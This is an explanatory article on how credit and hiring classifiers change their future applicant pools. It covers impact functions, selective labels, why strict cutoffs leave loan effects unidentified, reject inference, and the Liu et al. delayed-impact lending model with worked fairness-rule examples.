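# Estimating how a classifier's decisions change its future applicants without counterfactual experiments

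## How a lending or hiring classifier can change its future applicants

Banks, employers and universities often use a classifier to help decide which applicants to accept. A classifier is a rule that takes what the institution knows about a person and returns one of a few answers, here approve or reject. Most of these classifiers use a score. A statistical model fitted to the records of earlier applicants turns each application into a number, and a higher number means a better chance that the person will repay the loan, do the job well or finish the degree. American credit scores of the FICO type run from 300 to 850. The institution picks a cutoff and approves everyone above it, which researchers call a threshold policy. The share of a group that it approves is that group's selection rate.

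The online lender LendingClub had a minimum FICO score of 660 in 2012. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on judging risk when a lender sees repayment only for its own borrowers, reports 390,644 applications and 53,367 loans for that year, a selection rate of just under 14%. About 46% of the applications came from people below 660, none of whom got a loan. Most applicants above the cutoff got no loan either, so the cutoff was not the only criterion.

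Lenders usually judge a cutoff by the profits and losses it produces among current applicants. But a decision also affects the applicants themselves, some of whom will apply again. Its effect on an applicant's later score, finances or other outcome is called its delayed impact. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) gives the example of a bank that looks up an applicant's savings rate two years after deciding on the loan.

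### From one application to the next

Suppose a lender with a cutoff score of 620 approves a borrower with a score of 640. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes how such a loan can pay for professional training that leads to a raise, or turn into burdensome debt. The borrower's credit score tends to rise if she repays and falls if she defaults, so when she applies again, the lender applies the same cutoff to a different score. An applicant whom the lender turned down also returns with a new history, which reflects what she did without the loan.

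A default can determine the outcome of a borrower's next several credit applications. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), a post by economists at the New York Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, tracked the credit files of American borrowers who defaulted after a long pandemic pause in student-loan payments. Their average credit score fell from 567 to 476 in a little over a year. The economists expect most of them to have no access to traditional credit while the default stays on their record, typically seven years.

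A hiring classifier changes its future applicants by affecting who gains work experience. Someone who gets the job has more to show at the next interview, while a rejected applicant may have to explain a gap in employment.

### Three routes to the next applicant pool

The applicant pool is the set of people who apply in a given round and the distribution of their scores. A decision alters the pool most directly by changing the person it is about, as with the borrower above. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish decisions that change someone's real ability to repay, as paid-for training might, from those that change only the observable score. They add that the terms of a loan matter as well as the decision to grant it. Charging a risky borrower more interest makes her more likely to default.

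Decisions also change who applies. Pagan and colleagues discuss an admissions example in which a low admission rate in one round discourages members of a group from applying in the next. In the extreme case, nobody from the group applies. The average score among the college's applicants would change even if nobody's qualifications did.

People also prepare for these decisions. Once a college publishes its admission rule, some students study harder, while others pay for test coaching that raises their scores without making them readier for college. Loan applicants can open several credit lines to make their credit files look better. Much of this happens before the institution decides on an applicant, so comparing approved and rejected applicants afterward will tend to miss it.

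A classifier can change its future applicants by more than one route at once. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, consider a college that lowers its admission standard for one group. More children in the group's next generation then grow up with college-educated parents, and teenagers who now see a degree as attainable have a reason to work for it. The first effect takes a generation, but the second could begin within a year. Chouldechova and Roth also warn that predictions from models of such dynamics are very sensitive to the models' exact assumptions.

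The effect of a lending or hiring classifier on its future applicants is an example of performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the outcomes or the population they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain that the field's central device is a distribution map, which pairs every model an institution might deploy with the population that would result. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the standard model of delayed impact in lending fits this framework easily. By design, the map doesn't specify how a model changes the population, so a bank that wants to know what a loan does to applicants with a score of 640 needs something more specific.

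### When only the records change

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. The bank knows repayment outcomes only for those 4,000, of whom 169 defaulted. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. If the bank moves its cutoff, its records will change even if its applicants have not.

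Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe an extreme case in which everyone in a hypothetical population would repay. A single feature splits the applicants into groups of 90% and 10%, and any positive weight on it makes the lender reject the larger group. If the lender had records for all applicants, retraining would set the weight to zero, and the lender would approve everyone. With records only for approved applicants, the lender retrains on the smaller group, all of whom repay, and the best-fitting weight is the largest the model allows. Retraining therefore reinforces a bad rule even though the applicants don't change.

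A lender can find it hard to tell selective labels apart from delayed impact. The default rate might fall because earlier loans improved people's finances, or only because the lender raised its cutoff. Selective labels leave the lender not knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Even a lender that knew everyone's repayment behaviour perfectly could still not know how an applicant's finances would have developed with the loan and without it, which is what delayed impact depends on.

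### The impact function

Each applicant has two possible later outcomes. Write Y(1) for her score a year from now if the lender approves her and Y(0) for her score if it rejects her. The impact function is the average difference between the two among applicants with score x:

Δ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Suppose applicants with a score of 640 would average 650 a year after approval and 645 a year after rejection. Approved applicants gain 10 points on average, but Δ(640) is +5 because they would have gained the other 5 even if rejected. Some sources simplify by assuming that the expected change after rejection is zero, so Δ is the expected change after approval.

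Δ(x) can be small even when the chance of repayment is high. A very safe borrower whom one bank rejects may get the same loan from another, in which case the first bank's approval would have done almost nothing for her. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that ranking people by predicted risk and ranking them by how much a decision would help them are different tasks and can select different people.

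Δ is hard to estimate because it depends on an applicant's outcomes under both possible decisions, and an analyst can observe only one of them. The outcome under the decision the applicant did not receive is her *counterfactual outcome*. For a woman who got a loan and defaulted, it is the score she would have had if the bank had denied the loan. An analyst has to estimate it from other people's data, which can go wrong in a few standard ways.

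One problem is *confounding*, a difference between approved and rejected applicants that also affects their later outcomes. For example, a loan officer might learn in conversation which applicants have steady jobs and approve them without recording this information. The approved applicants will do better later, partly because of the loan and partly because of the job. Another problem is a lack of *overlap*, the condition that similar applicants had some chance of being approved and some chance of being rejected. LendingClub had no borrowers with credit scores below 660 in 2012, so its records contain no evidence of how a loan affects someone with a score of 600.

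An effect is *identified* if only one value of it fits the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose that among applicants with a score of 640, those the officer approved gained 20 points and those the officer rejected gained 5. If the officer chooses more or less at random among people with equal scores, the effect of approval is 15 points. If the officer chooses based on job security, the effect could be 15, zero, or even negative, because a steady job may have raised the approved applicants' scores by more than the loan lowered them. More data of the same kind would not narrow this down. Under a strict cutoff, applicants with equal scores all get the same decision, so there is no overlap between approved and rejected applicants, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proves a version of the result that the effect is then not identified.

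A *counterfactual experiment* deliberately gives some applicants a decision they would not otherwise have received. For example, the lender could take everyone between 600 and 620, just under its cutoff, and approve half of them by lottery. Because the lottery is random, steady jobs are equally common among those approved and those rejected, apart from chance, and the difference in their later scores estimates Δ for that range. Some of the lottery's winners will default, however, with the consequences described above. The experiment is more plainly uncomfortable in bail decisions, where it would mean releasing or detaining people by coin flip. Chouldechova and Roth also worry that the burdens of such experiments may fall mostly on one group.

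Even a properly randomized loan lottery can give misleading estimates if one applicant's loan affects other applicants' outcomes, a problem called *interference*. If a bank funds a dozen new cafés in one town, they take each other's customers, so a trial that funded only two of them would overestimate how well the dozen would do.

The alternative is a *model-dependent analysis*, whose conclusion depends on an assumed form of the impact function. The analyst assumes how repayment and default change a score, then computes the classifier's effect on future applicants from that assumption.

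### Three score bands

In a simple example, a lender sorts applicants into three score bands and knows each band's chance of repayment from past lending. A repaid loan adds 75 points to the applicant's score, a default subtracts 150, and a rejection leaves it unchanged.

| Score band | Chance of repayment | Calculation | Expected change from approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.60 | 0.60 × 75 − 0.40 × 150 | −15 |
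| Middle | 0.70 | 0.70 × 75 − 0.30 × 150 | +7.5 |
| High | 0.85 | 0.85 × 75 − 0.15 × 150 | +41.25 |

Approval helps borrowers on average when their chance of repayment exceeds two-thirds. In the low band, most borrowers repay and gain, but defaulters each lose twice as much as repayers each gain, so the average effect is negative.

The 75 and the 150 are assumptions that Liu, Dean and colleagues chose for a simulation in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), not measurements of what a loan does. A single penalty may not fit everyone. The New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports how far scores fell when borrowers who had been up to date became at least 90 days late: 74 points on average for those who started below 620, 140 for those between 620 and 719, and 177 for those above that. Replacing 150 with 74 in the low band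 moves the expected change from −15 to +15.4. The +15.4 is not necessarily right either, because the Fed's figures compare scores before and after a missed payment on one kind of debt and don't include people who never got the loan. But they do suggest that the −15 is sensitive to the assumed penalty.

The sign matters most to someone choosing a fairness rule. *Demographic parity* requires groups to have equal selection rates. *Equal opportunity* requires equal selection rates among the people who would succeed, which in lending means those who would repay. A lender can check demographic parity from its decisions alone, but checking equal opportunity also requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid, which the lender never observes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that restricting the check to approved applicants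 doesn't help, because they all got loans and the measured gap is therefore always zero.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants. The first has 20 people in the high band, 30 in the middle and 50 in the low band. The second has 40, 30 and 30. A lender that approves the top two bands selects 50% of the first group and 70% of the second, and raises the first group's average score by 10.5 points. To reach demographic parity without cutting loans to the second group, it must approve 20 more people from the first group, all from the low band. Equal opportunity would require about 22 more. If approval lowers low-band applicants' scores by an average of 15 points, parity reduces the first group's average gain from 10.5 to 7.5 points. If approval raises their scores by an average of 15.4 points, parity increases the group's gain to about 13.6. The lender can't tell from the scores or the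 repayment rates which case holds.

More elaborate models also depend on assumptions about how decisions affect applicants. In their work on delayed societal cost, Valdrighi and colleagues looked for policies that leave both lender and applicants better off once the population has responded. How much weight such a policy had to give fairness depended on how much repayment raises scores relative to the damage from default, a ratio they had to assume. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) notes that the impact function is difficult to construct in practice. The remaining question is how to find the function's true values, and the obvious place to start is the lender's own records.

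## Why past decisions alone do not reveal the effect

A lender with ten years of records knows each past applicant's score x, the decision D she received (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and perhaps her score Y a year later. It cannot compute Δ(x) directly from these records because Y is only one of the two outcomes for each applicant, Y(1) if she was approved and Y(0) if she was rejected.

Write p(x) for the share of applicants with score x whom the lender approved. The average outcome of approval among everyone with that score is a mixture:

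E[Y(1) | x] = p(x) · E[Y(1) | x, approved] + (1 − p(x)) · E[Y(1) | x, rejected]

The records show the average of Y(1), the outcome if approved, only for approved applicants, and the average of Y(0), the outcome if rejected, only for rejected applicants. If a lender decides case by case, some applicants at each score are approved and others rejected, so an analyst can try to estimate the missing averages from applicants with the same score who got the other decision. Under a strict cutoff, the approval probability p(x) is always 0 or 1, so there are no such applicants.

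Suppose the cutoff is 650, and rejected applicants with a score of 640 average 645 a year later. Without further assumptions, their average if approved could have been anywhere on the FICO scale from 300 to 850, so Δ(640) could be anything from −345 to +205. With more records, the lender could estimate the 645 more precisely, but the range would still be 550 points wide. The range includes zero whatever the recorded average is, so the lender can't tell whether approval helps or harms these applicants.

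### A function that ignores the decision

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove a general version of this result in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. An institution computes a prediction ŷ = f(x) from a person's features x, and the prediction can affect the outcome. For example, it may determine the interest rate that a borrower pays. The analyst wants to know

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

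This is the average outcome among people with features x if the institution gave them the prediction ŷ. The "do" means someone sets the prediction to ŷ regardless of what f would have returned. If the only possible predictions are "approve" and "reject", the impact function is M(x, approve) − M(x, reject).

The theorem is that if f is deterministic and predictions really do affect outcomes, data collected under f cannot identify M. The proof constructs a rival function:

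h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x))

The rival function h takes a prediction as an input, but its output doesn't depend on it: h always returns M(x, f(x)). Everyone in the records received the prediction f(x), so h and M match on every record, however many there are. Suppose the institution deploys a new model that gives a person with features x a different prediction, ŷ′. Because predictions affect outcomes, M(x, ŷ′) differs from M(x, f(x)) for some ŷ′, while h still returns the old value. We can't tell from the old records which function is right.

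In lending, h is the hypothesis that loans have no effect and that approved applicants would have done well anyway. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang compare the problem to fitting a regression with two perfectly correlated variables. If the lender approved everyone who scored above 650 and nobody else, "got a loan" and "scored above 650" have identical values in the data.

They also tried fitting a model anyway. They used census income data to simulate outcomes as βᵀx + αŷ, where α is the strength of the prediction's effect, and generated the predictions ŷ with a linear model close to βᵀx. With 200,000 data points, a linear regression on x and ŷ returned (1 + α)ŷ. If α were 0.5, raising someone's prediction by one unit would raise the outcome by 0.5, but the regression's estimate would be 1.5. When the researchers switched to a new prediction model, this regression did worse than one that left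 out the predictions.

The theorem is strong because it holds even under assumptions that make the effect easier to estimate. It assumes that predictions don't change anyone's features, that no hidden variable affects both predictions and outcomes, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. Recorded predictions can still be sufficient if they contain randomness or if the analyst makes certain assumptions about the shape of M.

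### Two impact functions for one set of records

Suppose a lender with a strict score cutoff of 650 is considering lowering it to 620. It will do so only if the newly approved applicants would gain points on average. For simplicity, suppose the lender also knows that rejection leaves scores unchanged. Its records show that approved applicants with a score of 650 gain 10 points on average, and that the average gain rises by 0.2 points for each point of score above 650.

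Two impact functions fit these records:

- The gradual function is Δ(x) = 10 + 0.2(x − 650) at every score.
- The steep function is the same from 650 up, but below 650 it is Δ(x) = 10 + (x − 650).

| Score | Past decision | Recorded average change | Gradual Δ | Steep Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 620 | Reject | 0 | +4 | −20 |
| 635 | Reject | 0 | +7 | −5 |
| 650 | Approve | +10 | +10 | +10 |
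| 680 | Approve | +16 | +16 | +16 |

If the new applicants' scores are spread evenly between 620 and 650, approving them raises their scores by an average of 7 points under the gradual function and lowers them by 5 under the steep one. The lender should therefore lower its cutoff if the gradual function is correct and keep it if the steep one is. It could not learn which is correct by lending at 650 for another ten years, because both functions would produce the same records.

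Both functions are plausible. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, as assumed earlier, the gradual function corresponds to about 70% of the new borrowers repaying and the steep one to about 64%. Both are also continuous at 650, so comparing people just above and just below the cutoff (a regression discontinuity) would give +10 in either case. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang warn that extrapolating reliably away from a threshold requires further assumptions.

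A lender thinking of raising its cutoff has the same problem in reverse, because it has never seen what happens to people above 650 who don't get a loan. The example assumed their scores would have stayed the same without one. If their scores would have risen by 15 points instead, the loan that seemed to add 10 points at 650 left the borrower's score 5 points lower than it would have been without the loan.

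### Repayment that nobody observed

In the example, the lender could look up everyone's later score. Repayment is a selective label, meaning that the lender observes it only for people it approved. This makes it hard to calculate Δ from repayment chances, as in the three-band example, because the lender lacks those chances for the people it is thinking of approving. Courts face a similar problem with bail, since they learn whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases him.

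*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi et al.) allows for two readings of the missing label, which in lending is whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The label may exist for every applicant but be hidden from the lender, or it may not exist until someone specifies a loan and grants it. The second reading seems more natural in lending, because repayment can depend on the interest rate and the amount.

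An example from *Hidden Tails* shows that visible outcomes can reveal little about a model's accuracy across all applicants. In lending terms, suppose a lender sees whether a quarter of its applicants repay, and half of those default. A model that predicts repayment for everyone and a model that predicts default for everyone are each wrong for half of the applicants in that quarter. If all the unseen applicants would repay, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants and the second for 87.5%. If they would all default, the error rates are reversed.

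Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, a family of methods for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid. The simplest fits a model to approved applicants and uses it to predict repayment for the rest. Chen and Astebro (2017) question whether lenders can infer the behaviour of rejected applicants directly from that of accepted ones. They describe two alternatives. The first, the economist James Heckman's two-stage statistical method, models the approval decision together with repayment, but they report that empirical studies found little promise in it. The second uses credit-bureau data on how rejected applicants performed with other lenders. These data record actual repayment, but only for people whom another lender approved, and on that lender's terms.

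A more formal remedy is to find a *shadow variable*, a characteristic that predicts repayment but has no influence on approval once repayment and the other characteristics are held fixed. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Michael Bücker finds no usable one at the German bank mentioned earlier or in a second, much larger application. He argues that this was inevitable because a lender that wants to predict repayment will use any recorded characteristic that helps, so the variables that are informative enough already influence approval.

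Reject inference is also hard to check because, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes, nobody can estimate a technique's accuracy without the true outcomes of the rejected cases. Researchers therefore look for data that include outcomes for nearly all applicants. Banasik, in *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*, used a sample from a lender that had accepted virtually every applicant. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) includes an experiment on synthetic applicants whose repayment the researchers knew. Training only on accepted applicants made the scoring model worse on every metric considered, and reject inference recovered some of the loss. However, selection in that experiment depended only on recorded features, which is the favourable case.

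*Hidden Tails* suggests setting a limit on how different the unseen applicants could be and reporting every result compatible with that limit. The paper tests this on LendingClub loans from 2012, whose outcomes are known, by hiding about 55% of them so that the hidden loans have three times the odds of default of visible loans with the same features. It then compares pairs of prediction models by their average error on their worst 5% or 10% of cases. An analyst who assumed that hidden loans were like visible ones would have picked a winner in all 120 comparisons and been wrong in 16. Allowing for the threefold difference settled only 37 comparisons, all correctly. I think this fairly illustrates how weaker assumptions avoid mistakes but leave many questions unanswered.

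Even perfect reject inference would reveal only who repays, not what a loan does to an applicant's future.

### What the loan officer knew

One advantage of a strict cutoff is that the analyst knows exactly why each applicant got her decision. Decisions based on loan officers' judgment provide overlap but risk confounding.

In the earlier example, an officer favours applicants with steady jobs but does not record their job status in the file. Suppose 100 people apply with a score of 640, and half of them have steady jobs.

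| Job | Approved | Rejected | Score change with loan | Score change without loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 40 | 10 | +17 | +12 |
| Insecure | 10 | 40 | −10 | 0 |

The loan adds 5 points for people with steady jobs and subtracts 10 for people with insecure ones, and Δ(640) is −2.5. But approved applicants gain 11.6 points on average and rejected applicants gain 2.4, so an analyst who sees only scores and decisions would estimate the effect of approval as +9.2. If the officer had recorded job security, the analyst could have compared approved and rejected applicants with the same job security and estimated the effect correctly.

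*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies cases like this, in which a decision-maker such as a judge sees more than the data contain. In general, the data then only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single value, the paper assumes overlap and that, among people with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is observed doesn't depend on what it is. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) notes that Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also assume no hidden confounders. The lender usually can't check such an assumption from its own records. Zemel's lecture *Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes causal assumptions as often untestable and singles out unobserved confounding as a special concern.

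Recorded information can also mislead. LendingClub's files record the amount requested for rejected applicants, but for approved applicants they record the loan amount, which the credit department may have reduced. An analyst who matches approved and rejected applicants on loan amount is therefore matching on two different quantities.

### Slow outcomes in a changing economy

Many outcomes take years to appear. *Hidden Tails* uses only mature LendingClub loans, meaning those already paid off or defaulted on. This works for loans from 2012, but it would distort the picture for last year's loans, because a borrower can default within months, while one who pays on schedule takes the full term. Educational outcomes can take even longer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, by Liu and colleagues, cites a six-year trial of data-driven student advising at Georgia State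 University that found a 7-percentage-point increase in graduation rates.

Someone the lender rejects in January may borrow from a competitor in March, while the lender is still waiting to observe her outcome. Y(0) is then her outcome after this lender's rejection, not her outcome without credit, and it would change if the competitor raised its standards.

Changes in the economy also affect borrowers' scores. If scores fall by 20 points during a recession, comparing them before and after the loan will make the fall look like an effect of lending. Comparing borrowers with rejected applicants over the same months helps only if the recession affected both groups equally. Under a cutoff, the rejected applicants all started with lower scores, and they may well be more exposed to layoffs. Liu and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on delayed impact, limit their analysis to a single round partly because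 economic background variables might dominate the effect of selection over longer periods.

Reforms cause the same difficulty. In 2017 New Jersey moved from judges' discretion toward algorithmic risk assessment in deciding whom to detain before trial, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. But the paper cautions that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from the effects of the broader movement for prosecutorial reform. Even an estimate that separates them correctly for one period may not apply to the next, when employers, lenders and courts behave differently.

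### When the score moves and welfare does not

So far the outcome has been a credit score, mostly because lenders have it on file. *The Long Arc of Fairness* notes that Liu and colleagues use the score as a proxy for financial well-being. But a person's score and well-being can change differently. A borrower who keeps up her payments by putting off dental work will see her score rise while her life gets worse. A family that avoids credit and builds savings becomes more secure, but its score may hardly change.

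Risk is another reason for the gap. In the three-band example, approval raises a middle-band borrower's score by 7.5 points on average. Suppose that default hurts her as much as losing 225 points would, rather than the 150 she actually loses, because she also loses sleep and the car she drives to work. Her expected change in welfare is then 0.70 × 75 − 0.30 × 225 = −15, so the loan lowers her expected welfare even though it raises her expected score.

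*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) contrasts tracking a performance variable such as a credit score with defining people's utility directly, for example by specifying how averse they are to risk. Liu and colleagues remark that many of their results still hold if Δ stands for a change in well-being instead of score. This is true mathematically, but the change is harder to estimate from data, because a lender can look up a rejected applicant's later credit score, while few institutions record that person's later well-being.

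### The two-variable mechanism

Liu and colleagues argue that their approach needs less causal knowledge than causal theories of fairness do, because it requires only understanding "the two-variable causal mechanism that translates decisions to outcomes".

One causal theory, counterfactual fairness, requires that an applicant's group not affect the decision about her, so a woman should get the same answer she would have got as a man. Checking this requires a model of how gender influenced her education, occupation and income. *The Long Arc of Fairness* considers it difficult or even infeasible in most cases to model the full process, including the cultural and historical reasons why fewer women choose engineering degrees. No one can run an experiment on that history. The effect of a loan decision is a narrower question, and because the lender controls the decision, a trial could in principle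 answer it.

The mechanism is more complicated than "two-variable" suggests. Zemel writes the same model as a set of equations in which the next score depends on the decision, repayment and the current score. Repayment has its own equation, which includes the applicant's group and unobserved factors. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this complexity by assuming that people with the same score are equally likely to succeed whichever group they belong to, and by using a single Δ for both groups. If one group has less family wealth to fall back on, a default may do its members more damage at the same score. The lender then needs a separate Δ for each group and has to understand at least part of how group membership matters.

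The effect of rejection is also unknown. Liu and colleagues assume it is zero on average, though they acknowledge that a denied credit inquiry can slightly lower a real applicant's score. They also show how to include a separate function for the effect of rejection, but using it would require estimating that function too.

The larger problem is that knowing which variables a mechanism connects is not enough to determine its values. The gradual and steep functions involve the same variables and would have the same causal diagram, yet they lead to opposite decisions about the cutoff. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some applications may need more domain knowledge and further research, but they assume in their analysis that Δ is available.

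## Analyses that assume the effect: the one-step lending model

Once someone supplies an impact function, calculating how a lending rule changes a group's average score takes little more than addition. Liu and colleagues did this in 2018 for a single round of lending, to find out whether fairness rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group actually raise its scores. Papers from 2026 still build on their model.

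### The model

People from a disadvantaged group A and a second group B apply to one bank for loans. Group j makes up a share gⱼ of the population, and a share πⱼ(x) of its members have score x. The bank chooses a policy τⱼ(x), the probability that it approves a member of group j with score x. It may set different cutoffs for the two groups, though Liu and colleagues note that this could face legal challenges. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x).

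The bank earns u₊ on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, on a default. Its expected profit from lending to someone with score x is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

The bank picks the policy with the highest total profit, sometimes subject to a fairness rule:

U(τ) = Σⱼ gⱼ Σₓ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) u(x)

The impact function has the same form. Repayment changes the borrower's score by c₊ and default changes it by c₋:

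Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Group j's average score then changes by

Δμⱼ(τ) = Σₓ πⱼ(x) τⱼ(x) Δ(x)

Rejected applicants add nothing to this sum, because the model sets the average effect of rejection to zero.

The bank's profit on a loan and the change in the applicant's credit score both rise with the chance of repayment. The bank and its applicants therefore agree on who should get a loan first, and differ only on how far down that ranking the bank should lend.

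### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues prove that, at any given selection rate, a threshold policy is best for both the bank and the group. Under such a policy, a group's outcome depends only on its selection rate. They plot the change in average score against the selection rate and call the result the outcome curve.

In the three score bands from earlier, approval changes a score by an average of +41.25, +7.5 and −15 points. Suppose 10% of group A is in the high band, 20% in the middle and 70% in the low band.

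| Selection rate | Whom the bank approves | Change in group A's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | The high band | +4.1 |
| 30% | The high and middle bands | +5.6 |
| 40% | Those and a seventh of the low band | +4.1 |
| 67.5% | Those and just over half of the low band | 0 |
| 100% | Everyone | −4.9 |

The slope of the curve at any point is the value of Δ for the next applicant in line. The proof assumes that Δ never decreases as the score rises. Under that assumption, a bank that works down from the highest scores reaches applicants with the same or lower Δ, so the slope never rises and the curve is concave. The assumption is doubtful near the top of the scale, because a borrower with a score of 820 can gain at most 30 points before reaching 850, less than the high band gains on average.

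A policy causes *active harm* if it lowers a group's average score. It causes *relative harm* if it leaves the average lower than a purely profit-maximizing policy would. Suppose the profit-maximizing bank approves only the high band of group A. Selection rates between 10% and 40% then leave the group's average score higher than the bank's policy does, rates above 40% cause relative harm, and rates above 67.5% cause active harm as well.

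### Why the bank stops early

The model's main assumption about the bank is that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when she repays.

With the +75 and −150 points of their simulation, a borrower who repays with probability p breaks even when 75p = 150(1 − p), or p = 2/3, as in the three-band example. A bank that loses R times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when p = R(1 − p), or

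p = R / (1 + R)

The minimum repayment probability at which the bank will lend is 0.80 for R = 4 and about 0.91 for R = 10. A bank with R = 4 therefore turns away people whose chance of repayment is between 0.67 and 0.80, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. The bank stops lending before it passes the peak of the outcome curve, so profit maximization cannot cause active harm.

The conclusion does not hold if the assumption is false. A lender that charges enough interest to bring its ratio down to 1 breaks even at a repayment chance of 0.50. It would lend to all three bands, which would lower group A's average by 4.9 points even without a fairness rule.

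### What the fairness rules do

If a bank's selection rate for group A is below the rate that most improves the group's average score, a fairness rule that raises it slightly will increase the improvement. A rule that raises the selection rate too far above that point can cause active harm. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline.

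The size of the group matters a great deal. In the same example, group B has 70% of its members in the high band, 20% in the middle and 10% in the low band, and the bank has a ratio of 4. In units of the profit on one repaid loan, the average high-band loan earns 0.25, the average middle-band loan loses 0.5 and the average low-band loan loses 1. Without a fairness rule, the bank approves only the high band, which is 10% of group A and 70% of group B.

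Under demographic parity, the bank can approve more of group B only if it also approves more of group A. If group A is 18% of the population, each extra percentage point of approvals earns 0.82 × 0.25 = 0.205 in group B and loses at most 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 in group A, so the bank keeps lending until it has approved 70% of both groups. If group A is 25% of the population, the losses on its low-band loans exceed the gains in group B, and the bank stops at 30%.

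| Group A's share of the population | Group A's selection rate under parity | Change in its average | Group A's selection rate under equal opportunity | Change in its average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | 70% | −0.4 | 73% | −0.8 |
| 18% | 70% | −0.4 | 30% | +5.6 |
| 25% | 30% | +5.6 | 30% | +5.6 |
| 40% | 10% | +4.1 | 10% | +4.1 |

The jumps are this abrupt only because the example has three bands, but the pattern matches the theorems. Both rules can do active harm when group A is small enough, because the bank then gives priority to keeping its profitable customers in group B. In this example, parity causes active harm and equal opportunity brings an improvement when group A's share is between about 17.9% and 20%. Liu and colleagues prove that such a range exists when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, repayment rises linearly with the score and group A's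 average-or-better applicants would gain from loans. They also found settings in which equal opportunity does harm and parity helps, so neither rule is safer in general.

Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, A. This happens when the bank approves a smaller share of group A than of group B overall, but a larger share of group A among people who would repay. Such a group is very unequal, with a few excellent borrowers and many poor risks. Equalizing approval rates among people who would repay then means approving fewer people from group A. Parity never reduces lending to group A if the bank was already approving a smaller share of that group.

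Mistakes in the scores also change the comparison. If the bank systematically underestimates group A's scores, it lends too little to the group, and a rule that raises the group's selection rate is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues therefore count measurement error as a reason in favour of fairness rules.

### The simulation with credit scores

Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 American credit records from 2003 to see whether these effects appear with realistic score distributions. They compared white and Black borrowers, weighting the groups 82% and 18%.

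With a loss-to-profit ratio of 4, demographic parity caused active harm to the Black group. Equal opportunity and profit maximization did not, and they led to similar changes in the group's average score. With a ratio of 10, none of the three policies caused active harm.

The break-even calculation helps explain the difference. Under parity, the bank lowers both cutoffs until the average repayment chance of the last applicants it approves in each group, weighted by group size, equals its break-even point. With a ratio of 4 and weights of 18% and 82%, it will approve a Black applicant with a 60% chance of repaying if the last white applicant it approves has a chance of about 84%. With a ratio of 10, the last white applicant would need a chance of about 98%. A stricter bank runs out of such applicants sooner, so under parity it stops at higher cutoffs.

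### Which inputs were data

| Input | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Distribution of scores in each group | Credit records from June 2003 |
| Chance of repayment at each score | The same people's later payment records, on all their accounts |
| Group weights of 18% and 82% | National demographic figures, not the sample |
| Loss-to-profit ratios of 4 and 10 | Chosen |
| +75 for repayment, −150 for default | Chosen |
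| No average effect of rejection | Chosen |

The data contain scores and defaults but no information about how a loan changes a score.

The measured inputs don't quite fit the model either. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which describes these records, gives 301,536 as the number of people in the sample, about 20% of whom had no credit score. People without scores were more likely to be Black, young or living in poorer neighbourhoods. The sample also represents people with credit records rather than applicants for a particular loan.

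Repayment is a bigger problem because the data label someone as in default if she fell at least 90 days behind on any of her accounts. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), whose authors prepared the data that Liu and colleagues used, puts this rate at 18% for a score of 620 but the chance of default on an individual new loan at only about 2%. Under the +75 and −150 assumption, the expected effect of approval is +34.5 points with the 18% rate and +70.5 with the 2% rate. The bank's expected profit also changes. The 2% rate seems closer to the right input for a bank assessing its next loan.

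The group weights matter because parity puts small groups at more risk. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) counts 133,165 white and 18,274 Black people in the same dataset, so Black people make up 12% of the two groups, not 18%. In the model, using 12% would either raise parity's common selection rate or leave it unchanged, and a higher rate would make active harm more likely.

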